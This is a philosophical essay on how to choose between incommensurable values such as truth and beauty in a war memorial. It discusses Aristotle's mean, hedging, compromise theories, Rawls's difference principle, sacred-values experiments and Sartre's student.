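In *Plural and Conflicting Values*, Stocker (1990) defended the mean. As Boot reports, Stocker agreed that fear and confidence don't lie on one scale but argued that they depend on each other. How much fear is appropriate depends on both the danger and what there is to win. Suppose a soldier is holding a bridge under heavy fire. He should probably stay if refugees are still crossing, and probably leave if the last of them crossed an hour ago. The danger is the same in both cases, but his fear should count for more in the second. Stocker thought that a courageous person fits the danger and the victory into one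 settled view, and needs no common unit to do so.

Boot accepts this analysis but thinks it leaves the practical problem unsolved, and Stocker partly agreed. He asked how one of two incommensurable feelings could be more of a mean than the other, and said that only a thorough study of commensurability could settle the matter. Stocker's reply is still partly successful, because it explains how someone can balance two very different things well or badly. A juror could likewise judge a design as a whole and consider how much text this particular stone will bear. But she could do so and still choose A or B, since the method doesn't favour the design whose two marks are closest together.

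### Balancing as a practical skill

Boot discusses several philosophers who think Aristotle's approach can help with conflicts between goods. Stuart Hampshire wrote that a trade-off in politics often aims at "a decent degree" of each conflicting value, and he called the result an Aristotelian balance. Finding this balance doesn't require an exchange rate, since the council only has to set a minimum for each value. If the minimum is 4 for both, only C passes. If it is 2, all three designs pass, and if it is 6, none does. Hampshire's idea therefore supports choosing the mixture only when the minimum for both values is above 2 and no higher than 5. The council may have a reason to set it there, for instance if any text scoring below 4 would mislead visitors about the war.

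Charles Taylor held that an Aristotelian framework lets us weigh the relative importance of conflicting goods. Such weighing is most useful when one good matters much more for the purpose at hand, as truth might for a memorial outside a courthouse. But in those cases it is as likely to lead us to an extreme as to a mixture.

Henry Richardson recommended looking for a "mutual fit" between values, so that they no longer conflict. A sculptor might discover that carving the soldiers' letters home into the stone, in their own handwriting, makes the memorial both more beautiful and more informative. If someone can find such a design, the council should build it. Boot's argument is about the conflicts that can't be resolved this way.

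Another Aristotelian idea, which Young attributes to S. R. L. Clark, is that each virtue fuses two contrary tendencies. Good taste in spending, for example, combines the desire to display wealth with the desire to conserve it. Young illustrates this with a passage from Aristotle's *Politics*. An oligarchy fines rich citizens who fail to serve on juries, and a democracy pays poor citizens to serve. Aristotle's mixed constitution does both, so everybody serves.

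This is a mixture, not a midpoint. A midpoint would halve the fine for the rich and the pay for the poor, which might persuade neither group to turn up. The mixed constitution works because the city can adopt both policies in full. A and B are harder to combine, since B's effect depends partly on having only names on the stone.

Jonathan Barnes objected that the doctrine of the mean can't be used to advise anyone. If I don't know what to do and you tell me to observe the mean, you have only told me to act as I should. Aristotle himself admitted that the instruction to choose the intermediate, as right reason determines it, is true but not at all clear. Bernard Williams went further and called the doctrine "better forgotten".

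*Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* replies that Aristotle never intended to provide a decision procedure. He compared a virtuous person to an archer, who has to allow for the wind and the slope of the ground, and whose target is wide enough for several shots to hit it. This defends the doctrine well as an account of character. But if we can't locate the mean until we know what we ought to do, we can't use it as evidence that C is the right design.

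### Extremes in life and politics

Robert Adams thinks that great values of extravagance compete with the value of a balanced life, and he denies that the golden mean is a complete ideal of virtue. Part of his reason is that someone who strikes a balance gives up something of a different kind, not just a smaller amount of the same thing. Suppose a nurse gives her whole life to patients whom nobody else will treat. If she had spent half her time on a comfortable practice, her life might have been very good, but it would have lacked the single-mindedness that people admire in her.

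Adams doesn't show that the extreme is better, since admiration is a rather poor guide to what someone should have done. We can admire the nurse and still think she owed more to her children. His view also suggests that variety matters. A city with a tasteful compromise in every square might be duller than one with a few uncompromising works, even if each compromise was sensible on its own.

Weber (1904), in *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis*, denied that the political middle deserves the reputation for objectivity it often has. He wrote that the "middle line" is not by a hair's breadth more *scientific* truth than the most extreme party ideals of the right or left. The English translation, *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, keeps the qualification by beginning the sentence with "Scientifically". People who quote only the words about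 the hair's breadth omit it, which makes Weber seem to say that the middle is never a better choice. But he had just said that a practical politician may have as much of a duty to mediate between opposing views as to take a side.

Levine, in *Max Weber on institutional neutrality*, points out that Weber also objected to people who call a "statesman-like" compromise neutral. The objection seems right, if only because the middle depends on where the parties stand. If one party adopts a more extreme programme, the midpoint moves towards it, even though the problem the programme is meant to solve has not changed.

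The middle does have an advantage when people are estimating a quantity. Suppose two historians estimate that 400 and 600 civilians died in the air raids, and the true number is 450. Their errors are 50 and 150, which average 100, but the average of their estimates is 500, which is off by only 50. The error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the estimates. This may be one reason the middle seems so reasonable. But both historians are estimating the same number in the same unit, whereas a historian who prefers A and a sculptor who prefers B may agree on every mark.

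Even if the jurors do disagree about a number, averaging may not lead them to the middle option. Suppose one juror gives truth 40 per cent of the weight and another gives it 60. If they average the two and use 50, the middle option still ranks last.

### When mixing beats taking turns

In some cases, we can show that a mixture is better without comparing the two goods. Suppose someone has ten free hours a day for music and Greek. She could give five hours to each every day, or alternate whole days between them. Which is better depends on what each extra hour adds.

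Suppose someone has ten hours a day for music and Greek, and each extra hour she spends on one of them in a day adds less than the hour before. For example, each pursuit might yield the square root of the hours she gives it that day. If she splits every day evenly, she gets about 2.24 of each per day. If she alternates whole days of music and Greek, she gets about 3.16 of one and none of the other each day, which averages about 1.58 of each. Splitting the day gives her more of both, so she doesn't need to know how much Greek a given amount of music is worth to choose it.

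Alternating whole days between two pursuits can be better for both than splitting each day evenly, if each extra hour spent on a pursuit adds more than the one before (increasing returns). Suppose a person has ten hours a day and each pursuit yields the square of the hours she spends on it that day. An even split yields 25 units of each per day. A whole day on one pursuit yields 100 units of it, so alternating yields an average of 50 units of each per day.

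| Daily yield from a number of hours | Even split | Whole days in turn (daily average) | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2.24 music, 2.24 Greek | 1.58 music, 1.58 Greek | Split |
| The hours themselves | 5 music, 5 Greek | 5 music, 5 Greek | No difference |
| Square | 25 music, 25 Greek | 50 music, 50 Greek | Turns |
| Square root for music, square for Greek | 2.24 music, 25 Greek | 1.58 music, 50 Greek | Neither |

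Increasing returns are common when work takes time to get going. Suppose someone has ten hours a day for two pursuits, and each day the first hour at either one is wasted and every later hour yields one unit. Splitting each day evenly wastes two hours and yields four units of each. Alternating whole days wastes only one hour a day and yields a daily average of four and a half units of each. Many activities have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns once people get tired, so the best plan might be to alternate half-days.

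This argument uses no exchange rate, but it makes some assumptions about each good separately. The amounts must lie on at least an interval scale. If the numbers only rank the days by how much music they produce, we could raise every square root to the fourth power without losing any information. That would turn the first row into the third, and alternating would win. The argument also assumes that her gain over two days is the sum of her gains on each day. This assumption fails if she forgets her Greek on the days she doesn't study it.

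Both pursuits must also have the same kind of returns. In the last row of the table, splitting the day is better for music and alternating is better for Greek, so she again faces a conflict between two goods.

Most importantly, the argument compares mixing with alternating, not with choosing one good for life. If she plays music for all ten hours every day, she gets 3.16 of music and no Greek. An even split gives her some Greek but less music, so it isn't better for both. Similarly, a split of seven hours and three gives her more of one good and less of the other than an even split does. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to mix two goods if one wants some of each, but they don't show that one should want some of each, or in what proportion.

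### A coin toss against the mixture

The city can't alternate between A and B, because it is building one memorial that will stand for a long time. The nearest equivalent is to toss a coin, which has an expected score of 5.5 for each value. C scores 5 for each, so the coin is better on both values in expectation.

This happens because C loses more than half of each option's advantage. A leads B by seven points for truth and B leads A by seven for beauty, but C keeps only three points of each lead. A mixture that kept half of each lead would score 5.5 on both values, which equals the coin toss's expected scores, and one that scored 6 on both would beat it. The council can test any mixture this way without an exchange rate between the two values. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since any lottery that gives A between a 43 and a 57 per cent chance has higher expected scores than C on both values.

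The council needs to know what its marks mean before it relies on this. If the beauty marks show only an order, C's 5 could just as well be an 8, and C would then beat the coin on beauty. The jury could get a scale that supports averages by asking what risks it would accept for beauty if all the possible memorials were equally truthful. On that scale, marks of 2, 5 and 9 mean that a sure 5 is as good as a 43 per cent chance of 9 and a 57 per cent chance of 2.

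A more cautious jury, one that cared more about avoiding an ugly memorial than about getting a magnificent one, might replace each mark with its square root. The extremes would then score 3 and 1.41, which average 2.21, and C would score 2.24. If the jury did this for both values, C would narrowly beat the coin on both. So a fairly modest change in attitude to risk would reverse the result.

Averaging each value separately also ignores how truth and beauty occur together. The toss between A and B has the same expected scores, 5.5 on each value, as a toss between a memorial that scores 9 on both and one that scores 2 on both. But the second toss produces a memorial that is either very good or very bad on both values, whereas the first is certain to produce one that is strong on one value and weak on the other. A council that isn't indifferent between the two tosses thinks that the value of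 truth depends partly on how much beauty comes with it, or the reverse, so it can't rely on expected scores for each value alone.

The coin toss will give the city either A or B, and neither is better than C on both values. So even if the marks are sound, someone who can't rank either option against C could reasonably ask how a lottery between A and B can be better than C when she knows that neither result will be.

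One answer is that the coin beats C at every exchange rate. But at every weight except 50 per cent, one of the extremes beats the coin, so a juror who had settled on a weight would choose that design. The coin is therefore most attractive to people who have no exchange rate, though they have the least reason to care about its winning at every rate. They can still accept the toss as one reasonable way to proceed, especially if the city will commission many memorials. If it builds A in half of its squares and B in the other half, it will achieve the averages that a single toss gives only in expectation.

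### Whether uncertainty favours the middle

People also defend the middle course as a hedge, a choice that limits the damage if one is wrong. If the correct weight for truth lies between 0.4 and 0.6, C is a poor hedge, because A and B score higher on average and can fall below C by only 0.2. But the council might be much less certain of the weight than that.

Suppose the correct weight is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest in some range. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, choosing A instead of C either gains 1.2 points or loses 0.2. The council should then prefer C only if it counts each point lost more than six times as heavily as each point gained. If the range is 0 to 1, so that either truth or beauty might count for nothing, choosing A either gains four points or loses three. C is then better if the council counts losses just over a third more heavily than gains, as many cautious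 people would. The case for hedging therefore depends on both how uncertain and how cautious the council is.

Savers hedge by buying shares in several similar companies, which can reduce their risk without reducing their average return. Choosing C also reduces risk, but it lowers the average by half a point. A design that scored 5.5 on both values would reduce the risk without lowering the average, because it would have the same average as A and B and the same total at every weight. The coin also has an expected total of 5.5 at every weight, but it doesn't protect against ending up with the wrong design.

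All of this assumes that there is a correct weight for the council to be uncertain about. Forrester, who thinks hard comparisons are hard because of our ignorance, can accept that assumption. But if truth and beauty are incommensurable, no weight is correct, so the council doesn't risk getting the weight wrong by choosing A.

The council may still be uncertain about ordinary facts, and there a hedge can make sense whatever one thinks about incommensurability. For example, A's truth mark of 9 might assume that visitors will read the long panels. If there is an even chance that most won't, which would reduce the mark to 1, A's expected mark for truth is 5. C also scores 5 for truth, because people will read its short text either way, and it is much more beautiful than A. In this case the uncertainty favours the mixture, as the council can see by looking at each value separately.

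But hedging doesn't always lead to the middle. *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* quotes Aristotle's advice to keep away from the worse of two extremes and to pull against one's own tendencies, because the mean is hard to hit exactly. If leaving the forced labourers off the memorial would be a grave wrong and a crowded surface only a pity, a cautious council should include every name that may belong there, even if that leaves the sculptor much less than half of the stone. And if most of the jurors are historians, they should distrust their liking for A and give the sculptors' arguments more attention than seems necessary, though they may still prefer A afterwards.

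## Compromises that need no common measure

The jurors may be able to agree on a memorial even if nobody can say how much beauty a panel of names is worth. They could guarantee each value a minimum, put one value first, share out the work, or look for a new design. None of these methods requires measuring truth and beauty on a common scale. But reaching agreement this way doesn't necessarily show which memorial the city ought to have.

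### Compromise between people and within one mind

Suppose a historian on the jury arrives convinced that A is the best design but votes for C. According to May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, she has made a moral compromise only if she still thinks A is better and gives way because others disagree with her. If the sculptors have persuaded her that C is better, she has simply corrected her view.

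By this definition, nobody can make a moral compromise alone. Someone who weighs truth against beauty by herself and decides on some of each has formed an opinion about which memorial is best. May's example is Ronald Dworkin's position on abortion, which emphasises both women's autonomy and the sanctity of life. Dworkin defended this position as the right answer, although it looks like a halfway point between two camps.

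When several people compromise, their acceptance of the result may help to justify it, even if each thinks its content is second-best. In a wider sense, a person can also compromise between her own values by satisfying each less fully than she could have. Because she has no opponent to satisfy, only the content of that compromise can justify it.

This is why Boot and Simon May can mean different things by "principled compromise". For Boot, a compromise is principled if its terms have a rational basis, such as correct weights for the two values. For May, it is principled if people make it because reasonable disagreement is itself a reason to give way, whether or not they need their opponents' votes. If the jurors agreed on C out of respect for each other and guessed how long the text should be, their compromise would be principled in May's sense but not in Boot's.

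May doubts that there are any principled compromises in his sense. He imagines a politician, Jane, who holds the best position on some issue. If she will achieve nothing without concessions, she has a pragmatic reason to make them. But suppose her party wins a decisive victory and can enact its whole policy. May disagrees with some philosophers who think she should still concede something to the minority out of respect. He argues that if a concession would make the policy fairer, she should correct her view, and if it wouldn't, she would be accepting a worse policy merely because some people prefer it.

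*What does morality require when we disagree?* objects that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we think mistaken. Disagreement can therefore change what is right all things considered, and might sometimes make a compromise right. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* (2018) also holds that reasons for compromising can be part of what makes a position best overall. These replies suggest that principled compromise is possible, but they don't show that Jane owes the minority a concession when she wins a vote, because she can respect the votes she loses without making one.

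### Integrity and the limits of compromise

A historian who votes for C while believing in A may feel that she has betrayed the record. In a book about this problem, the philosopher Martin Benjamin asks whether people can compromise without being compromised, according to the description at the online shop Loot. The Encyclopedia of Public Administration and Policy cites Benjamin on the idea that compromise shows weakness or a lack of integrity, and contrasts this with the advice we give to families, where people give something up because they value something beyond the dispute, such as the relationship.

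The same could be true of the historian. She cares about the record, but she may also care about finishing the memorial while the children of the dead are still alive. A vote for C might express her commitments as a whole better than a lone vote for A. Magni (2016) quotes Avishai Margalit's remark that our ideals show what we would like to be, but "compromises tell us who we are". But she would lose her integrity if she told visitors that C's shortened record was complete.

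Some compromises are wrong whatever they achieve for the people who make them. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) calls a political compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the United States Constitution, which left slavery in place and required free states to return people who had escaped it. He also considers the Munich Agreement of 1938 rotten, mainly because it was a pact with Hitler. He thinks shabby compromises can be worth making for the sake of peace, but people must avoid rotten ones "come what may".

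Margalit allows exceptions. Wendt (2024) points out in *The limits of compromise* that Margalit would not have condemned the Allies if they had accepted Adolf Eichmann's offer to trade the lives of a million Hungarian Jews for ten thousand trucks. Margalit permits such deals when they save people whom the regime threatens. He has also said he might accept a deal with an inhuman regime that used nuclear weapons to coerce others. Commonweal notes that he finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than with Hitler's, because he thinks only Hitler's attacked the idea of a shared humanity.

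Wendt argues that rotten compromises are wrong for ordinary moral reasons. Maintaining slavery is wrong whether or not anyone disagrees about it, and a compromise that requires someone to lie is wrong because lying is wrong. This seems right. To decide whether it may trade away the forced labourers' names, the council needs to know whether leaving them out would be wrong regardless of the compromise, and it doesn't need a special theory of compromise for that.

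May makes a similar distinction between two historical cases. Before South Africa's first democratic elections in 1994, the main parties agreed on a government of national unity, in which every party with enough support would be entitled to cabinet seats. May finds this acceptable because a coalition government violates no fundamental democratic principle. He considers the American compromises of 1820 and 1850 unacceptable because they permitted slavery in Missouri and the New Mexico territory. Even if opponents of slavery could not have prevented this, he says, that would make the compromises unavoidable but still not acceptable.

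### Minimum levels

People who want a decent degree of each value, as Hampshire put it, can set a minimum for each and choose freely among the options that pass. Suppose a town restoring an old theatre wants to keep the original plasterwork and also make sure the audience can escape a fire. It could reject every plan under which evacuation takes more than four minutes. It could then choose the remaining plan that saves the most plaster, or one that saves a little less but allows evacuation in three minutes.

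If the town sets a minimum exit speed, it doesn't have to decide how many seconds a ceiling is worth. The minimum also prevents a magnificent ceiling from making up for a dangerously slow exit, as it could under fixed weights.

James Griffin described a related pattern that he called discontinuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one version, in which once we have enough of one value, any amount of a second outranks any further amount of the first. For the theatre, this would mean that once the exit time reached four minutes, saving even a scrap of plaster would be better than any further gain in safety. The town can set a minimum without accepting such an extreme ranking.

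A minimum level for one value is most convincing when it is set without considering the others. Fire engineers can calculate how quickly smoke would fill the auditorium without knowing anything about the plaster, but they can't calculate how much risk is acceptable. If the town would have insisted on three and a half minutes in a building with bare walls, its concern for the ceiling has already influenced the minimum, and it has made a trade-off without admitting it.

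The method also rejects options that miss a minimum only slightly. A plan that takes four minutes and one second and saves the whole interior loses to one that takes exactly four minutes and saves nothing. As with the memorial, the minimums may rule out every option or leave several, and the method has no rule for either case.

### Strict priority

Another method is to rank the values themselves and let a lower one count only when options tie on every higher one. Philosophers call this lexical priority because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, by the second letter only when the first letters match. John Rawls ranked equal basic liberties above equal opportunities, and equal opportunities above his principle for distributing income. By this ranking, a society above a minimum level of welfare becomes less just if it gives up some basic liberties for economic growth, however rapid.

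Boot quotes John Broome's doubt about such rankings: "it is implausible that any value lexically dominates any other". If road safety had strict priority over convenience, a city would have to keep lowering its speed limit as long as doing so saved any lives, perhaps until traffic moved at walking pace. Convenience would count only when two traffic plans were equally safe, which almost never happens. Most people accept some extra danger for a great deal of convenience, and it is unlikely that they are all confused.

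Broome's doubt is less damaging when the higher value can be satisfied completely. The council might insist on naming everyone who qualifies, including the forced labourers, before it considers beauty. Many designs have room for the full list, so they tie on naming, and beauty decides between them even though naming has strict priority.

Wendt explains that May has since defended a strict priority of his own. May thinks a government may make concessions on racial equality only to achieve more racial equality later, so it must justify them "in the currency of racial equality". This needs no common measure, because it compares amounts of a single value. But it does require predicting that a concession will lead to more equality, and governments have often called an injustice temporary.

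Wendt favours a weaker kind of priority, in which rules against lying or killing come before any comparison of costs and benefits but may give way if the consequences of breaking them are sufficiently better. This is easier to believe than a priority without limits, but deciding what counts as "sufficiently better" involves the kind of weighing that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

### Taking turns and dividing the work

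Margalit tells a story about Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister famous for compromising. When asked whether he wanted tea or coffee, Eshkol answered, "Half and half." The joke is that some competing goods are ruined by mixing. But Eshkol could have enjoyed both by having tea at breakfast and coffee after lunch.

People can compromise by taking turns, pursuing one value fully for a time and then the other. Whether this produces more of both than a daily mixture depends on how much each extra hour adds, but people can agree to it without knowing that, because they only have to count turns. However, equal turns may not be equally valuable. A couple might alternate each year between her home town and his, and find that the year their child was born mattered more than the next three. Taking turns is also impossible when a decision can't be reversed, such as the decision to amputate a leg.

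People can also divide the work so that each of them serves one value, but this often just moves the conflict to the person who coordinates the work. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer speaks for the accused and the prosecutor for the public, leaving the judge to balance the two. If the city put B in the square and the historical record in the town hall, the sculptor and the historian could each work without interference, but the council would still have to divide the budget and decide which work deserved the better site.

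Boot suggests a division of this kind between whole societies. No society can fully achieve every value, so he thinks different societies may reasonably adopt different compromises, as long as they all recognise fundamental ethical principles and minimal requirements of justice. The world as a whole would then preserve values that a single global ranking would lose.

This is attractive if we care about variety in the world, but people live in one society at a time. Someone who badly wants a freedom that her own country ranks low gains little from other people enjoying it elsewhere, unless she can move there.

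### Making an aim more specific

Henry Richardson looks for a "mutual fit" between values by making a vague aim more specific until it no longer conflicts with the others. Suppose a city archive wants to open old hospital files to researchers but also protect patients' privacy. Stated this broadly, the aims conflict over every file. But the archivists might ask what privacy is for here and conclude that it protects living people from exposure. They could then open the files of patients who have died and keep the others closed.

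If they are right about what privacy is for, nobody has given up any of it. The researchers get the old files, though not every file, and nobody has to calculate how much research a patient's secret is worth.

But there are usually many ways to make an aim more specific. The archive could close every file for 50, 100 or 150 years, and each rule would stop the two aims from conflicting on paper. If the archivists choose 100 years because it leaves researchers enough to read, they have made a trade-off and presented it as a definition of privacy.

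It is also easy to water down an aim while making it more specific. The jury could define truth as "containing nothing false". B would then be perfectly truthful, since all its names are correct, and the conflict between truth and beauty would disappear. The historians would rightly complain that this isn't what they meant. One safeguard is to ask the people who care most about an aim whether the new version captures what they wanted, ideally before they know which option it favours. They need judgment to answer, but only about one value at a time.

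### Finding a new option

Sometimes people can find an option that serves both values better than any they had considered. Students at a library might want quiet while parents want a story hour, and the librarian is deciding how to divide the hours between them. Then someone suggests soundproofing an unused storeroom. This plan is better for both groups than any timetable, so the librarian can choose it without a common measure of the two values. May wouldn't call it a compromise, because neither group accepts less than it wanted.

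This is the best way to deal with a conflict when it works. But the storeroom costs money, so the library may now have to choose between soundproofing and books. And once people have made all the improvements of this kind, any further gain for one value is a loss for another, and they need a different method.

The search can also become an excuse for not deciding. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* warns politicians against assuming that every compromise must rest on common ground. That assumption makes it harder to reach what the essay calls classic compromises, in which each party gains by sacrificing something.

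### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls's difference principle permits only the inequalities that do most for the worst-off. It relies on the idea that higher pay can encourage talented people to produce more, and that some of this extra wealth can go to everyone else. The table shows the incomes of all three groups in Boot's example of the three policies and in a second example he uses to test the principle.

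| Policy or society | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian policy | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Difference principle | 300 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Welfare policy | 100 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Society P | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Society Q | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The difference principle selects the one of the three policies that gives 300 to the worst-off group. Choosing it over the egalitarian policy is easy, because all three groups earn more, so only someone who objects to the wider gaps has a reason to resist it.

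The welfare policy is a harder comparison because its average income is higher, 800 against 700, and both the middle and the best-off groups do better under it. But the worst-off would get only 100 instead of 300. The difference principle rules it out for that reason alone, so no one has to decide how much fairness 100 units of average income are worth.

The principle avoids that exchange rate by giving the worst-off strict priority. Suppose a fourth policy offered incomes of 299, 7,000 and 11,000. The principle would still rank 300, 700 and 1,100 higher, because one unit for the worst-off counts for more than any gain to the others. Broome's doubt about strict priority seems to apply here too. Rawls could reply that people would choose the principle if they didn't know their place in society, but someone in that position might well risk one unit for the chance of several thousand.

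G. A. Cohen objected that the difference principle isn't entirely just. Boot illustrates this with societies P and Q. The principle requires us to choose Q, because its worst-off members have 200, while those in P have 100. But the best-off in Q earn 50 times as much as the worst-off, compared with twice as much in P. If this gap is due to luck, such as being born with a rare talent, it is hard to call Q completely fair. Rawls himself thought that such morally arbitrary factors shouldn't influence how a society distributes welfare.

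Cohen concluded that the difference principle is a compromise between fairness and greater welfare. He could still prefer to live in Q, where everyone has more, but he held that Q's advantage over P is greater welfare and that we should not call it greater justice. Rawls disagreed, since he regarded the principle as a requirement of justice.

Adding a society R, with incomes of 190, 300 and 400, tests whether the difference principle avoids weighing or only postpones it. The principle still selects Q, because the worst-off get 10 more there than in R. Someone who thinks large undeserved gaps are unfair in themselves may prefer R. But she might not want to reduce the lowest income to 100, as in P, to narrow the gap further. She then has to decide how much of the poorest people's income a narrower gap is worth, which is the kind of question the principle was meant to avoid.

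People who care about inequality only because of how the worst-off live can apply the difference principle without weighing fairness against welfare, but people who also care about the gap between the worst-off and everyone else will still have to weigh the two. Boot adds that the principle works only for this conflict.

### Experiments on sacred values

Margalit distinguishes two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, everything can be exchanged, so compromise is always possible. In the religious picture, some things are holy, and bargaining over them betrays them. He thinks we need both pictures to understand politics. Psychologists have tested what happens when negotiators use the economic picture with people who hold the religious one.

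In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people reacted with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. But most early experiments used North American students and unrealistic scenarios. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) therefore surveyed people with a direct stake in a real conflict, including 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

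All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade-off over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One contained only the painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the last added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table shows one experiment for each group.

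| Participants | Painful compromise | Added money | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year for each family for 10 years from Israel | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
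| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

In two of the other experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

When material benefits were added to the deal, participants who weren't absolutists were less angry about it and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect. Moral absolutists were more outraged and more inclined to support violence.

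The symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' opposition. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, or that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. Halving the odds reduces the share of people by less than half. It would lower a group's share of intensely angry people from 40 to 25 per cent, for example, but a change of that size could still decide an election.

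These concessions did not simply make the deals better bargains. Under the settlers' deal, for instance, Israel already didn't have to admit any refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation changed little in practice. The concessions also didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted effect. The results were also less complete for violence than for anger. Symbolic concessions had only a marginally significant effect on settlers' average support for violence, and the researchers reported no such effect for the students.

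Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, later found a similar reaction to money in Iran. Some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more strongly of a deal to end it when the deal included money. This result is very uncertain because, according to the blog Irtiqa (2010), only 11 per cent of the 72 participants, about eight people, said that Iran shouldn't give up the programme however great the benefits. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, then studied how Iranians respond to material incentives and to penalties such as sanctions.

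In a 2018 article on the Library of Social Science website, Scott Atran says that his research with Jeremy Ginges and Douglas Medin found that material incentives can backfire among Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review that draws on Atran's work, also warns that buying off devoted adversaries could backfire. The range of countries is encouraging, but most of these studies involved the same few researchers, so the studies are not independent replications.

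Sacred commitments may be more flexible than people claim. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a trade-off that violates a sacred value when someone describes it as routine or tragic. This is compatible with what Ginges and colleagues found, because people may accept a loss under one description and reject it under another. A hospital director might be outraged if a colleague offered to sell a place on the transplant list, and still accept a budget that pays for fewer transplants.

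The experiments are better evidence about how to negotiate, and they don't show that land and money lack a common measure. An offer of money can be insulting because it suggests that the other side thinks you are for sale, and it would be just as insulting if your land did have a price. If the historians regard the record as sacred, the sculptors shouldn't offer to pay for a new reading room in return for shorter panels. They might do better to give up something they hold equally sacred, such as the bare surface of the stone.

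### Ending a dispute without resolving the conflict

If the sculptors made such an offer and the historians accepted it, their dispute would end. But the conflict between truth and beauty would remain, because the memorial would still lack letters that belong in the record. Boot similarly argues that even if everyone agreed to adopt the difference principle after careful discussion, the inequalities it permits would still be undeserved, leaving what he calls an ethical deficit.

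A new option can resolve the conflict itself, as the soundproof room did, because people who care about both values have a reason to prefer it even without a deal. Making an aim more specific can also resolve the conflict if the new version captures the point of the old one. Minimum levels and strict priority can resolve it only if the values themselves support the minimum or the ranking. If the parties chose four minutes because it was the only figure they could all accept, they have ended their dispute about safety, but people may still be in danger.

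Taking turns, dividing the work and exchanging symbolic concessions usually end only the dispute, but that is still worth a good deal. May thinks people should keep to a compromise even if they made it for purely pragmatic reasons. The historians would therefore be wrong to campaign for longer panels as soon as the sculptors had given up their bare stone. But the sculptors shouldn't tell the historians they have lost nothing. As Boot says, the losing side's claim may be just as legitimate as the winning side's, and recognising this can keep the winners from treating the losers with contempt.

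## Choosing when no reason is decisive

Suppose the jurors have tried and failed to find a compromise between design A, the full record, and design B, the work of pure form. Neither is better, and they are not equally good, but the council still has to choose one. If it builds B, the historians may complain that the choice was arbitrary. How serious that complaint is depends on what they mean by "arbitrary".

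### What "arbitrary" can mean

B's beauty is a reason to build it, so they are mistaken if they mean that the council had no reason at all for its choice. The council differs in this way from a young man in one of André Gide's novels, who pushes a stranger out of a moving train for no reason.

A different complaint is that the council had no decisive reason to build B, meaning a reason that shows B to be at least as good as A. This is true if A and B are incommensurable, but the council would also have had no decisive reason to build A.

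People also call a choice arbitrary when somebody makes it on a whim or for an irrelevant reason. Chang imagines a judge who must give first prize in a piano competition to either Anastice or Beatrice. If the judge chooses Anastice because she played the judge's favourite Chopin, Beatrice can rightly object, since the prize is for musical talent. The council would make the same mistake if it built B because the chairman enjoyed the sculptor's company.

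A choice can also be arbitrary because nobody can hold the decision-maker to account. A mayor acts arbitrarily in this sense if she builds the better of two designs but refuses to explain her choice or hear objections. If a council explains why it couldn't rank designs A and B and then draws lots in public, its choice isn't arbitrary in this sense, even though no reason favours the design it draws.

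When a council decides what to build and the values at stake are incommensurable, it follows only that the council has no decisive reason for its choice. It can still have good reasons for what it builds, ignore its whims and answer to the public. So a choice between incommensurable values need not be capricious.

### Sartre's student

The best-known example of such a choice comes from Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. A student came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. The student wanted to avenge his brother by joining the Free French Forces in England, but his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. If he left, she would fall into despair.

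He had to choose between helping his mother, which he was sure to do if he tried, and trying to help a whole nation, which might fail. If he set out for England, he might get stuck in a camp in Spain, or arrive and spend the war filling in forms.

Sartre thought that no moral doctrine could settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight. The Christian command to love his neighbour left open whether he owed more to his mother or to his fellow patriots. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means didn't settle it either, because he risked treating the soldiers who fought for him that way if he stayed, and his mother if he left.

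The student hoped to decide by his feelings, staying if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replied that only staying would prove he loved her that much, so the student couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. Advice wouldn't help either, because a student who consults a priest of the Resistance already knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

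The argument about feelings is hasty, because a son who has looked after his mother for years has plenty of evidence about how much he loves her. But even if he knew his feelings perfectly, he couldn't tell from that whether he ought to follow them.

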